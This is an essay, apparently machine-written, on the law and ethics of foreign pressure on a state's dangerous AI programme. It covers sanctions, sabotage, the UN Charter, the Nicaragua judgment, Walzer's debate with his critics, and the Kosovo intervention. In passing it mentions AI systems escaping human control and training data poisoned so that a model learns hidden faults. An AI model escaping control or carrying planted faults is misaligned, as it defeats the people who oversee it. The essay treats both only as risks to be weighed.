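# When may other countries put pressure on a state over a dangerous AI programme?

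## Outside pressure on a state's AI programme: measures, dangers and law

Outside pressure is anything foreign governments do to make a state stop or change an AI programme that they believe endangers people, when its government refuses to do so. The programme may be run by the state or by a company on its territory, and the pressure can range from public criticism to armed force. Lawyers and philosophers have long argued about when such pressure is justified, mostly over massacres, dictatorships and nuclear weapons. Some hold that outsiders must respect a political community's right to settle its own affairs, even when it settles them badly. Others hold that a state's protection from outsiders depends on its respect for human rights. The same dispute now arises over a state's use of AI to surveil its own people, the sale of advanced chips, and proposals to block superintelligence, meaning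 AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks.

### The range of measures

Governments have seven main ways to press another state, listed here roughly from the mildest to the most severe.

| Measure | What it does, and to whom |
|---|---|
| Criticism | Damages the government's reputation with its own people and with other states |
| Conditions on trade or aid | Make a benefit to the state depend on a change of policy |
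| Refusal to sell | Deprives the programme of foreign goods, software or services, such as advanced chips |
| Targeted sanctions | Penalise named persons and firms, or stop trade in named goods |
| Comprehensive sanctions | Cut the whole population off from most foreign trade and finance |
| Covert sabotage | Damages the programme's computers, data or power supply while the saboteur stays hidden |
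| Armed force | Destroys the programme's buildings and equipment, and may kill people in and around them |

The order is only rough, because a non-violent measure can do more harm than a violent one. The United States has kept a near-total trade embargo on Cuba since 1962, and in January 2026 President Trump threatened tariffs against any country that supplied the island with oil. Jose Atiles writes in Verfassungsblog's *Weaponizing Necessity* (2026) that Cuba's fuel supply fell by about 90 per cent, and that hospitals short of electricity and supplies struggled to provide medical procedures that more than 96,000 people needed. Atiles is a severe critic who calls the policy a state crime, and part of the shortage came from the disruption of Venezuelan oil exports that same month. But few acts of sabotage against a computing centre would harm as many people. The threat also put pressure on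 countries outside the dispute, such as Mexico, which had been selling Cuba oil. Three weeks after the threat, the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency statute Trump had relied on gives a president no power to impose tariffs.

### Danger at home, danger abroad

Danger at home is harm or serious risk that a state's AI programme imposes on the state's own population, and danger abroad is harm or serious risk that it imposes on people in other countries. Either may be deliberate, as when police use AI to pick out members of a minority for detention, or a risk that a government runs while pursuing another goal.

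Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, sort the catastrophes they fear from advanced AI into four kinds: loss of control, misuse by malicious or careless people, war between great powers, and the entrenchment of harmful conditions such as a global authoritarian regime. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose researchers regard human extinction as the default result of building superintelligence soon. Many people in the field think that too pessimistic, but the list is useful even to those who reject the forecast. An authoritarian government that entrenches itself with AI deliberately harms its own people first, whereas loss of control would be unintended and would threaten every country, including the one that ran the programme.

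These differences change what outsiders have to show. Critics of a surveillance system can point to its victims, but a laboratory training a system it may be unable to control has injured nobody yet. Its government may sincerely think the risk is small, so foreign governments would be pressing it over a probability on which experts disagree. However, they would be speaking for their own citizens, who bear part of the risk and never agreed to it, whereas a government that objects to repression elsewhere has to explain why the matter concerns it.

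A dangerous AI programme often belongs to a private company, and international law does not treat everything a company does as an act of its state. In the leading case, from 1986, the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, ruled on American support for the contras, an armed movement fighting Nicaragua's government. The judges did not find enough American control over the contras to make the United States responsible for everything they did, but held it responsible for its own acts of arming, training and funding the movement and distributing a manual that encouraged unlawful killings. By the same reasoning, a state is responsible for the contracts it gives an AI company, the licences it grants and the data it hands over. It may also be responsible for failing to act, since states have a duty not to let others use their territory to harm foreign countries.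 Other countries also have a practical reason to address the government, because only it can lawfully order the company to stop.

### Lawful, permissible, legitimate, effective

Outside pressure on a state's AI programme raises four separate questions: whether it is lawful, whether it is morally permissible, whether the government applying it has the standing to do so, and whether it will work. Almost any combination of answers is possible, though people often confuse the questions. A donor may break no law by ending aid to a poor country over an AI dispute, and still do wrong if the aid was feeding people. Government agents who secretly disabled a foreign system hours before it escaped control might break the law and have the support of most people.

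Standing, or legitimacy, concerns which country applies the pressure. A government that demands a halt to a rival's programme while running a similar one invites the accusation that it wants an advantage. The United States faces a version of this charge over computer networks. According to *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026), Washington has avoided saying whether an intrusion into foreign networks violates sovereignty as such, which leaves its own spies room to work, while it treats the theft of American model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system) as a national-security matter. A hypocritical government can still be right that a programme is dangerous, but its hypocrisy weakens its claim to be the one that enforces the remedy.

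Whether pressure works is a factual question, but the answer affects whether the pressure is justified. Harming people to achieve a result is much harder to defend when the result is unlikely. The US embargo on Cuba, for example, has not brought down the country's communist government in more than sixty years.

### The Charter rules on force

The basic law on force is in the United Nations Charter of 1945. Article 2(4) requires member states to refrain from "the threat or use of force" against one another. Because the article covers threats, a government that publicly promises to bomb a data centre unless training stops may breach it before carrying out any attack.

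There are two exceptions, and one is self-defence. Under Article 51 a state may defend itself, alone or with allies, "if an armed attack occurs". Training a dangerous model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. A government that wanted to strike would have to stretch the article to cover pre-emption (force against an attack about to happen) or prevention (force against a danger that may arise later).

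The other exception is a decision of the Security Council, a body of fifteen states whose decisions bind all UN members. Under Article 39, the Council determines whether a threat to the peace exists. It may then order measures without force under Article 41, such as cutting off trade and communications, or turn to military action under Article 42 if it considers those measures inadequate. Article 39 does not require that anyone has already been harmed, so the Council could treat an AI programme as a threat to the peace.

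A Security Council decision needs nine votes and the agreement of all five permanent members: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. A party to a dispute must abstain from decisions on peaceful settlement under Chapter VI of the Charter, but not from decisions on sanctions or force under Chapter VII. The United States, which Kurosaki calls "the world's leading AI power", could therefore veto any such measure against its own programme, and China could do the same.

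Article 2(7) of the UN Charter, also often cited in these arguments, bars the United Nations from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state, except for enforcement by the Security Council. It does not govern what one state does to another. That falls under the rule of non-intervention, which comes from custom, the general practice that states accept as law. The Nicaragua judgment contains the rule's standard formulation.

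### The Nicaragua test and economic pressure

Besides supporting the contras, the United States had mined Nicaraguan ports and attacked oil installations. It had also ended economic aid, cut Nicaragua's sugar quota by 90 per cent and, in May 1985, imposed a trade embargo. The International Court of Justice applied a two-part test to these acts. An intervention is unlawful if it bears on a matter that sovereignty leaves each state free to decide, such as its political and economic system or its foreign policy, and if it uses coercion to influence that choice. The judges called coercion the "very essence" of prohibited intervention but did not define it.

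Support for the contras plainly failed the test. The judges accepted the economic measures in a single sentence, without giving reasons, saying they were "unable to regard" these measures as a breach of the customary rule. Elsewhere they added that a state need not keep trading with another unless a treaty or another specific duty requires it to. A refusal to sell chips therefore starts from a fairly strong legal position.

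Other passages count against intervention over an AI programme. When the United States complained of Nicaragua's military build-up, the judges answered that only rules that a state has accepted can limit its armaments. A government that has signed no treaty on AI could argue by analogy that no rule limits its computing centres. When the United States accused Nicaragua of violating human rights, the judges replied that Nicaragua could not do so with impunity, but that force was not an appropriate way to secure those rights. The United States also could not take forcible counter-measures on behalf of Nicaragua's neighbours, because only the victims of a wrong short of an armed attack could respond with counter-measures, and those had to be proportionate.

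The first part of the test still leaves other countries some room to apply pressure, because a state is not free to decide matters on which international law already binds it. If a programme breaks a human-rights treaty or a duty owed to other countries, a demand that it stop may fall outside the non-intervention rule. This depends on whether such a duty exists, which is far from settled for the risks of advanced AI.

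The legality of most economic pressure is disputed because states disagree about what counts as coercion. In a 1970 declaration that the judges treated as evidence of customary law, the UN General Assembly condemned the use of economic measures to coerce another state into giving up its sovereign rights. Western governments have never accepted that this covers ordinary sanctions. In June 2025 the Assembly voted by 116 to 51, with 6 abstentions, to create an annual day against "unilateral coercive measures" and to urge states again to refrain from economic measures contrary to international law. In the debate, reported in the United Nations' *General Assembly Proclaims 4 December International Day against Unilateral Coercive Measures*, China's delegate objected that such sanctions put one country's laws above international law and bypass the Security Council. The European Union's delegate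 replied that its own measures target specific actors and spare food, medicine and humanitarian aid. Canada's delegate pointed out that several supporters of the text impose sanctions themselves.

That November a United Nations committee voted 123 to 15, with 39 abstentions, to adopt a text on the economic coercion of developing countries. Opposition to a particular embargo can be much broader. In October 2025 the United Nations General Assembly condemned the embargo on Cuba by 165 votes to 7, down from 187 to 2 the year before. Assembly resolutions like this do not bind states, but they make it hard to claim that there is a settled custom in favour of sanctions. Western governments also accept that economic pressure can be coercive. Since 2023 the European Union has had an Anti-Coercion Instrument, which, according to *Trump's Tariff Wars and the Fracturing Global Economy*, allows it to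 respond with tariffs to economic coercion against itself or a member state.

A measure that passes the non-intervention test may still break a treaty. The embargo on Nicaragua violated a 1956 treaty of friendship and commerce with the United States. The treaty had an exception for measures "necessary" to protect essential security interests, but the United States could not rely on it. The judges held that the American government could not decide for itself what was necessary, and they saw no evidence that Nicaraguan policies it had criticised for four years had become a threat in May 1985. A government that cites AI risk under a similar clause would need evidence of the danger and some explanation of why it acted when it did.

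When a measure breaches a legal duty, the state that took it has two main defences besides self-defence. It can call the measure a counter-measure, which is an otherwise unlawful act taken in response to an earlier wrong by the target state. Or it can plead necessity, which requires a grave and imminent peril. Both defences are hard to apply against a programme that has so far only created risk.

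### Sabotage and the law of networks

The law on covert sabotage is even less settled. Kurosaki finds three camps among governments. France and the African Union hold that any unauthorised entry into another state's networks is unlawful. Most Western states consider it unlawful only if it causes physical damage or loss of function, or interferes with the work of government. The United Kingdom does not accept a separate rule of sovereignty in cyberspace and relies on the principle of non-intervention alone. The United States has not committed itself.

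The first two camps would consider wrecking a training cluster unlawful. Only the first would consider copying a model's weights unlawful, since the original goes on working. Poisoning the training data so that the model learns hidden faults falls between these two cases, because the damage may not show for months or years. It can also be cheap. Researchers found that an attacker could have corrupted parts of the datasets behind major models for as little as 60 dollars. Kurosaki is concerned with protecting AI infrastructure, but the same gaps in the law would also protect from legal responsibility a government that wanted to slow a programme it feared.

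### The traditional conditions for force

Moral argument about war is much older than the Charter, and its conditions for the use of force are still the usual starting point:

- Just cause: the wrong or danger is grave enough to warrant force.
- Right intention: those who use force mean to end that wrong or danger, and are not using it as a pretext for other gains.
- Last resort: milder measures have failed, or clearly would fail.
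- Proportionality: the expected harm is not excessive for the good that force can be expected to achieve.
- Proper authority: the decision comes from a body entitled to make it.
- Reasonable prospect of success: force has a real chance of achieving its aim.

Some of these have parallels in law. The judges in the Nicaragua case found that the American campaign was not necessary for El Salvador's defence, because it began months after the Salvadoran government had beaten back the main rebel offensive. They also found that the mining of ports was out of proportion to whatever aid the rebels had received from Nicaragua.

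Writers on sanctions have adapted the conditions for a just war, because an embargo, like a siege, can kill people who have no say in the policy it is meant to change. Proportionality is easy to apply to sanctions, and it counts harm to patients in hospitals without power as well as lost revenue. Last resort needs more adapting, since governments usually choose sanctions as the alternative to war. The test becomes whether they first gave criticism and negotiation a fair chance, and a fast-moving AI programme may leave little time for that. Just cause is harder still, because it depends on what a state must do to lose its protection from outsiders, and the political theorist Michael Walzer and his critics disagree about that.

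## Walzer and his critics on when a state loses protection from outsiders

Walzer (1977) argues in *Just and Unjust Wars* that a government can oppress its people badly without losing its protection from foreign armies. He bases this on the rights of individuals. Four critics answered that his view sacrifices individuals to states, and Walzer (1980) replied to them in *The Moral Standing of States*. The debate was about tyrannies and invasions, so parts of it need adjusting before they apply to an AI programme that may never hurt anybody.

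### From individual rights to the rights of states

Walzer starts with people's rights to life and liberty, which he takes to include a right to shape the policies that govern their lives. People exercise that right together. Over a long time, shared experience and cooperation give them a common life, with its own institutions, loyalties and ways of settling quarrels. A state exists to protect this common life, and its rights to territory and independence come from that task. If the people have no common life, or the state does not defend the one they have, the state may have no moral claim to defend itself.

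Alsace and Lorraine, which France and Germany both claimed in 1870, are an example. Germany based its claim on medieval title and a shared language, and France based its claim on having governed the provinces for two centuries. Walzer thinks the wishes of the inhabitants, most of whom were apparently loyal to France, should have settled the matter. He also agrees with a point the English philosopher Henry Sidgwick made in 1891, twenty years after Germany annexed the provinces. Because the right belongs to the community and can change as the community changes, a French war to recover the provinces would become aggression if the inhabitants eventually stopped wanting to return to France.

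On this account, communal integrity is a people's right to shape its political life without foreign coercion, and individuals hold that right jointly. Citizens owe duties to one another but none to their government, which Walzer calls merely their instrument, so a tyrant has no claim on anyone's obedience. Foreigners, however, always deal with a state, which is a people and its government together, and they have to decide how to treat the two together.

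Walzer says that foreigners must presume a "fit" between a government and its people, meaning that the government in some way reflects the people's history and traditions and is more than a gang ruling for its own benefit. He argues that foreigners know too little about a country's loyalties and resentments to judge for themselves, and that they owe a historic community this presumption as a form of respect. A second presumption follows, that the citizens would resist an invasion, because people generally value their own communities. An invader would thus force them to risk their lives for something they are entitled to keep. Walzer concedes that if nobody resisted, the invasion would be a lesser crime or no crime at all.

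It follows that a state can be illegitimate at home and legitimate abroad. (Legitimacy here means a state's claim to be obeyed or to be left alone, not the standing to apply pressure.) The test at home is roughly democratic, while abroad almost any kind of fit between a government and its people is enough. People living under a dictatorship are always free to rebel, but they are also free not to, perhaps because they think a rising would fail, feel loyal to the leader, or have simply got used to him. A foreign army that liberated them would override that choice.

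One of the four critics, the political theorist Charles Beitz, has never been sure what "fit" means. In *The Moral Standing of States Revisited*, Beitz (2009) points out that the word means in one place something outsiders must presume, in another a standard of legitimacy, and in a third a fact that can hold even when a state is objectively illegitimate. The ambiguity matters in practice because good evidence can overturn a presumption about facts, but it is less clear what evidence could overturn a duty of respect.

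### Mill on self-help

Much of this comes from an 1859 essay on non-intervention by the English philosopher John Stuart Mill. He argues that a foreign army cannot make a people free, just as nobody can make another person virtuous by force, because freedom depends on virtues that people are most likely to develop while fighting for it themselves. A people that struggles for free institutions and fails is still self-determining, but it stops being so if a neighbour sets up those institutions on its behalf. Walzer notes that, given Mill's view of liberty, such interventions must fail, which is a stronger claim than that they usually turn out badly.

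The doctrine is harsh because it gives people who lose a struggle within their own country no right to be rescued, even from bloody repression. One commentator called it a Darwinian definition of self-determination, meaning survival of the fittest within national borders. Walzer thinks this is mostly true but does not see why it counts against the doctrine.

Mill also made an exception that Walzer drops. He thought that peoples he considered barbarians had no rights as nations, and that foreigners could rule them for their own improvement. He wrote this when Britain ruled India, and it shows how conveniently a powerful country can conclude that others are not yet fit to decide for themselves.

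Even for peoples his rule covered, Mill allowed foreign help against a foreign army. In 1849 the Hungarians were holding their own in a revolt against Austrian rule when the Russian tsar sent troops to put it down. Mill argued that Britain could honourably have threatened to fight on the Hungarian side, because Russia's intervention had already prevented the Hungarians from determining the outcome themselves.

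### Walzer's exceptions

Walzer permits foreign force in three situations. One is secession, where a state contains more than one political community and one of them is fighting to leave. He requires the secessionists to have rallied their own people and made headway first, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a separate community exists. Another is counter-intervention in a civil war, as in Mill's Hungarian case. The outside power should aim only to cancel out the earlier interference, so that local forces can win or lose on their own.

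The exception most relevant to danger at home covers governments that massacre or enslave their own people. In his reply to his critics, Walzer added governments that expel very large numbers of people. A people facing slaughter does not have to fight first to justify outside help, since its helplessness is the reason to intervene. His model is India's invasion of East Pakistan, now Bangladesh, in 1971. That March the Pakistani government had turned its army on the province, with officers carrying lists of politicians and intellectuals to kill, and millions of people fled to India. In December India defeated the Pakistani army in two weeks and left without imposing political controls. India was also glad to weaken an old enemy, but Walzer accepts mixed motives so long as the rescuer does roughly what the victims want. He thinks the United States failed that test in Cuba in 1898, when it drove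 out a brutal Spanish army but refused to recognise the Cuban rebels and then occupied the island for three years.

Walzer calls anything less than massacre, enslavement or mass expulsion "ordinary" oppression, and overthrowing it remains the citizens' own business. Under his rule, a government that used AI to watch everybody and jail its critics would keep its protection from foreign armies, unless the system also served one of those crimes. The list of crimes that trigger the responsibility to protect, a doctrine that governments endorsed at the United Nations in 2005, is almost as short as Walzer's.

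### The Swedish chemical and the Nicaraguan revolution

Walzer describes a case without violence to show that his argument does not depend on the horrors of war. He imagines a country called Algeria, where revolutionaries promise a secular democracy but create a military and religious dictatorship. The regime permits no civil liberties and returns women to subordination under men, but it has deep roots in the country's history and religion. The Swedish government owns a chemical that, if added to Algeria's water supply, would turn every Algerian into a Swedish-style social democrat. They would feel no loss, and their new regime would respect everyone's rights. Walzer assumes that his readers much prefer Swedish social democracy, but is still certain that the Swedes should not use the chemical.

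The chemical kills nobody, so proportionality cannot explain why using it would be wrong. Walzer argues that the Algerians' religion and politics are values for the Algerians, and that a foreigner's preference cannot override them. He accepts that a people can have a right to a state that violates their rights, though this seems paradoxical.

The example proves less than it seems to. The chemical rewrites people's minds without their consent, which would be wrong even if done to a single hermit, so it is hard to tell how much of the reader's reaction has to do with communities. It also replaces everything at once. Suppose it only made the regime's police physically unable to torture prisoners. The Algerians would keep their religion, their constitution and their opinions. Walzer's reasons have much less force against this weaker chemical, because it is hard to describe torture as part of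 what the Algerian people have made together. His example also confines the harm to Algerians. If the regime were pouring poison into the Mediterranean, its deep roots in Algerian history would not give Spain or Italy a reason to tolerate the poisoning.

Walzer's second example is a real revolution, the Sandinistas' overthrow of the Somoza dictatorship in Nicaragua. The Sandinistas lost the first round of the civil war in August and September 1978 and won the second in the summer of 1979. The philosopher David Luban, one of Walzer's critics, thought foreigners should have saved them from the first defeat. Walzer points out that between the two rounds they re-armed, with some outside help, and brought new groups into their coalition, which required them to commit themselves fairly explicitly to a certain kind of regime. He argues that a foreign army arriving in September 1978 would have cut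 that bargaining short. The intervening state and whichever rebels it preferred would then have decided the character of the new government.

Walzer thought that a request from the rebels would not have justified sending troops. In his view, only rebels with the visible support of a clear majority could validly invite a foreign army, and by then they would no longer need one. This rule is much stricter than that of the eighteenth-century jurist Emer de Vattel. As Beitz recalls, Vattel thought a plea from an oppressed people was enough to show that the union between people and government had dissolved.

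The Nicaraguan case is decent evidence that who wins a revolution, and how slowly, affects its results. Walzer's account leaves out the people whom the dictatorship killed or imprisoned during the bargaining, and Luban would have supported a war on their behalf.

### Doppelt, Luban and Beitz

All four critics thought Walzer protected too many governments, but for different reasons. Richard Wasserstrom, reviewing the book in 1978, asked how an attack aimed narrowly at a tyrannical government could deprive its subjects of anything when they had no rights left to lose. The other three looked more closely at what a state is.

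Gerald Doppelt argued that a state may be the aggressor against its own people. On Walzer's own account, aggression is a crime because it makes people choose between their rights and their lives. A government that rules by terror forces the same choice on its subjects, so a foreign army that comes to their aid is doing what any state may do for a victim of invasion. Doppelt also denied that the result of an internal struggle deserves much respect. If it reflects only which side had more guns, he thought it had no better claim to be called self-determination than the result of a struggle in which foreign troops took some part. South Africa under apartheid was one of his main cases, but Walzer thought it fell within his own exceptions because its black activists described their people as virtual slaves or as a nation fighting for liberation.

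Luban proposed a different rule for just wars, which would allow a proportionate war in defence of "socially basic human rights". A socially basic right is one that people need before they can enjoy any other right, as Mueller (2006) explains in *Michael Walzer on the Moral Legitimacy of States*, a master's thesis on the dispute. These rights include security rights, against killing, torture and assault, and subsistence rights, to healthy air and water and to adequate food, clothing and shelter. Luban argues that outsiders owe non-intervention only to legitimate states, and that a state is legitimate only if its people consent to be governed. He thinks foreigners can sometimes see plainly that this consent is missing, and he cites Nicaragua in 1978. His rule would not allow war for the sake of democracy or social justice, but it would still have exposed a great many governments of the time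 to attack.

Beitz objected to the idea of self-determination itself. It is odd to call a junta's decision the people's choice if nobody else can contest it, so self-determination requires reasonably fair institutions. In *Political theory and international relations*, Beitz (1979) therefore makes a state's autonomy depend on the justice of its domestic institutions. He also thought it plainly false that states are more or less self-enclosed, because trade and politics already tied them together so much. It is less clear that he wanted wars of reform, since in the book he sets military intervention aside and discusses only non-violent interference.

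### Walzer's reply and the rejoinders

Walzer accused his critics of confusing a government's standing among its own citizens with its standing among foreigners. He answered Wasserstrom that subjects of a tyranny still have one right that an invasion takes away, the right to decide for themselves whether and when to revolt. He replied to Doppelt that no regime survives by force alone, because soldiers and police come from families, villages and classes, and they will not fight long or well for a government without some social support. Even if that support is passive or ignorant, he argued, foreigners may not overrule it.

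Walzer answered Luban that a right gives its holder, rather than officials, the authority to decide certain things. Communal rights give peoples the same kind of authority. So a list of universal rights still leaves open who may enforce them, and under Luban's rule that power would in practice go to foreign officials. Walzer adopted Wasserstrom's phrase for the critics' approach, "the utilitarianism of rights", meaning that it treats the enjoyment of rights as a total to be increased, by force if necessary. He thought rights become enforceable only inside a political community that has come to recognise them.

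Walzer answered Beitz by pointing to Cuba, Yugoslavia and Iran, where internal decisions and revolutions had changed the fate of the population more than foreign markets had. He also warned that any future global authority would sometimes be as brutal as national governments are, and that people would have nowhere left to flee from it.

Beitz, Doppelt and Luban all published replies later in 1980, and Luban's, *The Romance of the Nation State*, did the most damage. Luban argues that Walzer's picture of a nation glosses over class conflict and repression. He gives the example of ordinary oppression in a medium-sized dictatorship, with several dozen executions a year, a few hundred cases of torture and a few thousand political prisoners. If the people and their government formed a union, he argues, the jails would not be so full. He adds that foreigners are less ignorant than Walzer supposes,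 since they can consult scholars, expatriates, travellers and spies.

The point about knowledge seems right, since intelligence agencies and human-rights organisations often know more about a country's prisons than most of its citizens do. Mueller observes that Walzer could drop the argument from ignorance and rely on the respect that foreigners owe to a community. But this would weaken Walzer's position, because he would have to show that the community has a stake in what its government does, and large numbers of prisoners are evidence against this.

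When Beitz returned to the dispute in 2009, he conceded that none of Walzer's critics had thought hard enough about what self-determination is or why people should value it. He now gives some moral weight to a political culture, even one with objectionable values, because people build their identities and plans around it and interference can wreck both. But he values it for what it does for individuals, and he thinks Walzer gives it too much weight. He still bases the case for rescuing people from their government on human rights standards that apply whether or not the local culture accepts them.

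### Armies and sanctions

Most proposals for putting pressure on a state over AI involve trade, whereas Walzer was writing about military force. In a footnote to his reply, Walzer says that he does not mean to rule out every use of diplomatic and economic pressure, and that the line will be hard to draw. He does rule out any "external determination of domestic constitutional arrangements", by whatever means. The Swedish chemical is an example of such interference without soldiers.

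The two parts of Walzer's argument apply to different kinds of pressure. The first, the expectation that citizens will fight and die for their country, applies to invasions and hardly at all to a refusal to sell chips. The second, that foreigners may not take a people's political decisions for it, applies to anything coercive enough to do so. A government that withholds chips until a laboratory abandons one training run leaves the rest of the country's politics alone, much as the weaker chemical does. A comprehensive embargo that lasted until the country adopted a different constitution would be close to the Swedes' intervention, and would hurt many more people.

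In a 2006 preface to his book, Walzer allows more than the footnote suggests. He defends what he calls force short of war, such as arms embargoes, compulsory inspections and patrolled no-fly zones. He thinks governments may use these measures to prevent aggression or massacre as well as to stop it, because they rarely have the unpredictable and often catastrophic consequences of war. The measures must not deprive civilians of food and medicine. But he reserves their preventive use for brutal regimes that have attacked or massacred people before and may do so again. That would rule out using them against a peaceful democracy with a reckless AI company, even if the company were the most dangerous in the world. His categories rest on the assumption that danger comes from bad governments, but the danger of losing control of AI need not come from one.

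The philosopher John Rawls set out a more graduated approach in *The Law of Peoples* (1999). As Mueller summarises it, states that respect human rights should first publicly criticise those that do not, then deny them economic assistance and other benefits of cooperation, and use force only in grave cases. But Rawls gives stronger protection than Walzer to countries he calls decent, which are not liberal but respect human rights and consult their people to some extent. In his view, liberal states should not use even economic or diplomatic sanctions to make these countries change. If such a country ran an AI programme that endangered only its own people, Rawls's rule would seem to forbid sanctions unless the danger counted as a violation of human rights.

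### Risks that a people accepts, and risks it does not know about

Suppose a parliament debates whether to let an AI system run the country's hospitals and power grid. It publishes the safety assessments, hears the objections and votes to go ahead. Foreign experts put the chance of a deadly failure at one in fifty. If the damage would stay inside the country, communal integrity protects this decision about as firmly as it protects anything, because the people have weighed a danger to themselves in their own way. Foreigners who think the decision is foolish may still criticise it.

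The human-rights standard gives less protection to a state whose citizens voted for the system. People can consent to be governed without consenting to every gamble their government takes, and those who voted against the system have the same right to security as those who voted for it. But if outsiders could overrule every risky vote on behalf of the losing side, no democracy would be safe from interference. Under a sensible version of the standard, the vote would probably protect the state from interference when the risk is moderate, but not when it is catastrophic.

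Even Walzer has a reason to hesitate over protecting a state whose AI programme risks catastrophe. He borrows from Edmund Burke the idea that a community is a contract among the living, the dead and those not yet born. If the contract includes the unborn, today's majority may not have the right to stake the community's whole future on a technology. Walzer does not draw this conclusion, and it would be awkward for him, because somebody outside the present majority would have to enforce it.

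A government that hides the risk has a weaker claim to protection from outsiders. Part of the case for leaving tyrannies alone is that their subjects may have judged them tolerable, and people cannot judge a danger they do not know about. If a ministry secretly connects an unreliable system to the power grid, the public's calm is not evidence that it consents. Secrecy is not one of Walzer's exceptions, so it would not justify an invasion. The obvious remedy is for foreigners to publish what they know. This respects communal integrity better than any sanction could, because it returns the decision to the people it belongs to. It may not be enough if the government censors the news or jails those who repeat it.

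AI also makes one of Walzer's factual assumptions less plausible. He treats a regime's survival under challenge as a sign that it has some support, because it needs soldiers and police drawn from the population. Wasserstrom already thought this assumption unrealistic for modern states. A government that could watch everyone automatically, with few staff, might survive hatred that would have brought down an older dictatorship. Its survival would be poor evidence of any fit between government and people. Mill's advice to struggle for freedom also assumes that a struggle is possible, and Barnett and Scher fear AI partly because it might entrench a regime against such a struggle.

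### Risks imposed on people in other countries

Walzer's principle of communal integrity gives a state little protection when its AI programme endangers people abroad. Walzer wants borders to protect a people's ability to work out its own affairs. People in other countries take no part in that process. They cannot vote on the programme or bargain over it, and the government running it is not theirs to overthrow. A state that exposes them to a serious risk makes an important decision about their lives without them, which is what communal integrity forbids foreigners to do. So a threatened country can appeal to Walzer's own principle when it demands that the programme stop.

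A dangerous AI programme abroad entitles a threatened state to complain, and probably to refuse trade, but not yet to fight. Walzer allows a state to strike first only under a sufficient threat, which requires all three of a manifest intent to injure, active preparation that makes the intent dangerous, and a situation in which waiting greatly increases the risk. He denies that a rival's growing power is enough. An AI laboratory might well meet the condition about waiting, if its system could soon become impossible to contain, but it would not meet the condition about intent, since a government that loses control of an AI system does so by accident.

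The police can stop someone who is making explosives in a flat because it recklessly endangers the neighbours, even if that person means them no harm. Walzer builds much of his theory on a comparison between states and individuals, but he has no international equivalent of reckless endangerment, perhaps because he had armies in mind as the threat. Adding one would be natural, but hostile governments could easily abuse it by claiming to find recklessness in almost any advanced technology.

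Walzer holds that an intervention is unjust if it subjects third parties to terrible risks, as an American threat of atomic war over Hungary would have done in 1956. Bombing the laboratories of a nuclear-armed state could also endanger many countries that had no part in the dispute. By the same reasoning, an AI programme that endangers those countries is hard to defend as one nation's free choice.

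The human-rights standard applies more directly to danger abroad. On Luban's account, basic rights belong to persons, so the wrong is the same whether the victims live in the laboratory's country or outside it. People whom a sanction or a raid would hurt have the same rights wherever they live, so any test of proportionality has to count the harm to them in full.

### Harm and the probability of harm

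The human-rights standard can also cover a harm that is only probable, though this is less obvious. Luban's examples are executions and torture that have already happened to somebody. But his list of rights includes a right to healthy air and water, and a factory that poisons a river violates that right before any identifiable person falls ill. He also speaks of defending rights, and a defence that had to wait until someone was injured would often be useless. Luban later wrote about preventive war as a separate subject.

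It needs a threshold, because airports, dams and power stations all impose some chance of death on people who never agreed to it. A reasonable threshold would consider how large the risk is, how cheaply the government could reduce it, and whether the people who bear it share in the benefits.

Proportionality then depends on estimates of the risk. If a programme has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing ten million people, the expected toll is 10,000 deaths, more than in many massacres. A raid that killed 500 people and ended the programme would look proportionate. But if the true chance is one in 100,000, the expected toll is 100, and the raid does five times as much harm as it prevents. Experts' estimates of the risk from advanced AI differ by at least that factor of 100. Even if the higher estimate is right, 999 out of 1,000 such raids would kill 500 people without preventing any deaths.

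Some philosophers would reject the sum altogether. Robert Nozick, who coined the phrase "utilitarianism of rights", held that rights limit what anyone may do to a person and are not a quantity to maximise, and Walzer agrees. On this view, the 500 people have a claim against the attacker that a small chance of saving others does not cancel. A refusal to sell chips kills nobody directly, so a government can justify it on much weaker evidence of danger than it would need for an attack.

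Writing about the invasion of Iraq, Walzer argues that a government going to war is not morally allowed to be optimistic about the harm the war will do, because it imposes the risks on other people. By the same reasoning, when estimates conflict, a government planning to sabotage or bomb an AI programme may not assume that everything will go smoothly, and the government running the programme may not choose the most reassuring forecast of a danger that foreigners would share.

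## Kosovo and Libya: force used to protect a foreign population

NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999 and Libya in 2011, both times with the declared aim of protecting people from their own government. The UN Security Council had authorised the use of force in Libya but not in Yugoslavia. The two wars come closest to a practical test of the human-rights standard when the pressure is armed force.

### Kosovo, 1999

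Kosovo was a province of Serbia with a large ethnic Albanian majority. In 1989 the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević stripped it of its autonomy. The Albanians first responded peacefully, with protests and parallel public institutions, according to *Sovereignty and human rights*, a textbook chapter on the ethics of war. Later in the 1990s the Kosovo Liberation Army took up arms. A Serbian offensive in 1998 killed 1,500 Kosovo Albanians and drove thousands more out of the country. That autumn the Security Council passed two resolutions demanding that Serbia stop attacking civilians, but neither permitted force. After a negotiated deal collapsed, NATO began air strikes on 24 March 1999.

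NATO never asked the Council to vote on the war, because Russia and China were certain to veto it. Two days into the bombing, Russia proposed a resolution demanding that it stop, which the Council rejected by 12 votes to 3. Under the Charter, a failure to condemn a war does not authorise it, though NATO's defenders sometimes cite this vote as approval after the fact.

NATO bombed for eleven weeks, flying more than 14,000 strike missions and sending no ground troops. The bombing did not protect the Albanians while it lasted. Serbia had forced about 200,000 of them out of Kosovo before the first strike, and it expelled people faster and more viciously once the bombing began. By the end, about 750,000 were refugees abroad. High-flying aircraft could do little against soldiers and police in the villages, so NATO also bombed infrastructure in Serbia that civilians depended on. The political theorist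 Terry Nardin, in *From Right to Intervene to Duty to Protect*, objects that relying on bombs shifts the harm of a war from the intervening forces to the people on the ground.

Serbia withdrew in June, most of the refugees went home within weeks, and the United Nations took over the province. Many Kosovo Serbs then fled reprisals. On balance the war probably left the Albanians much safer, though nobody knows how many people Milošević would have expelled if NATO had not intervened.

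### What "illegal but legitimate" means

On Sweden's initiative, an independent commission led by the South African judge Richard Goldstone and the Swedish politician Carl Tham investigated the war. It concluded in 2000 that the intervention was "illegal but legitimate". The war was illegal because the Security Council had not approved it. The commissioners thought it legitimate because diplomatic options had been exhausted and because the war freed most of Kosovo's people from long oppression.

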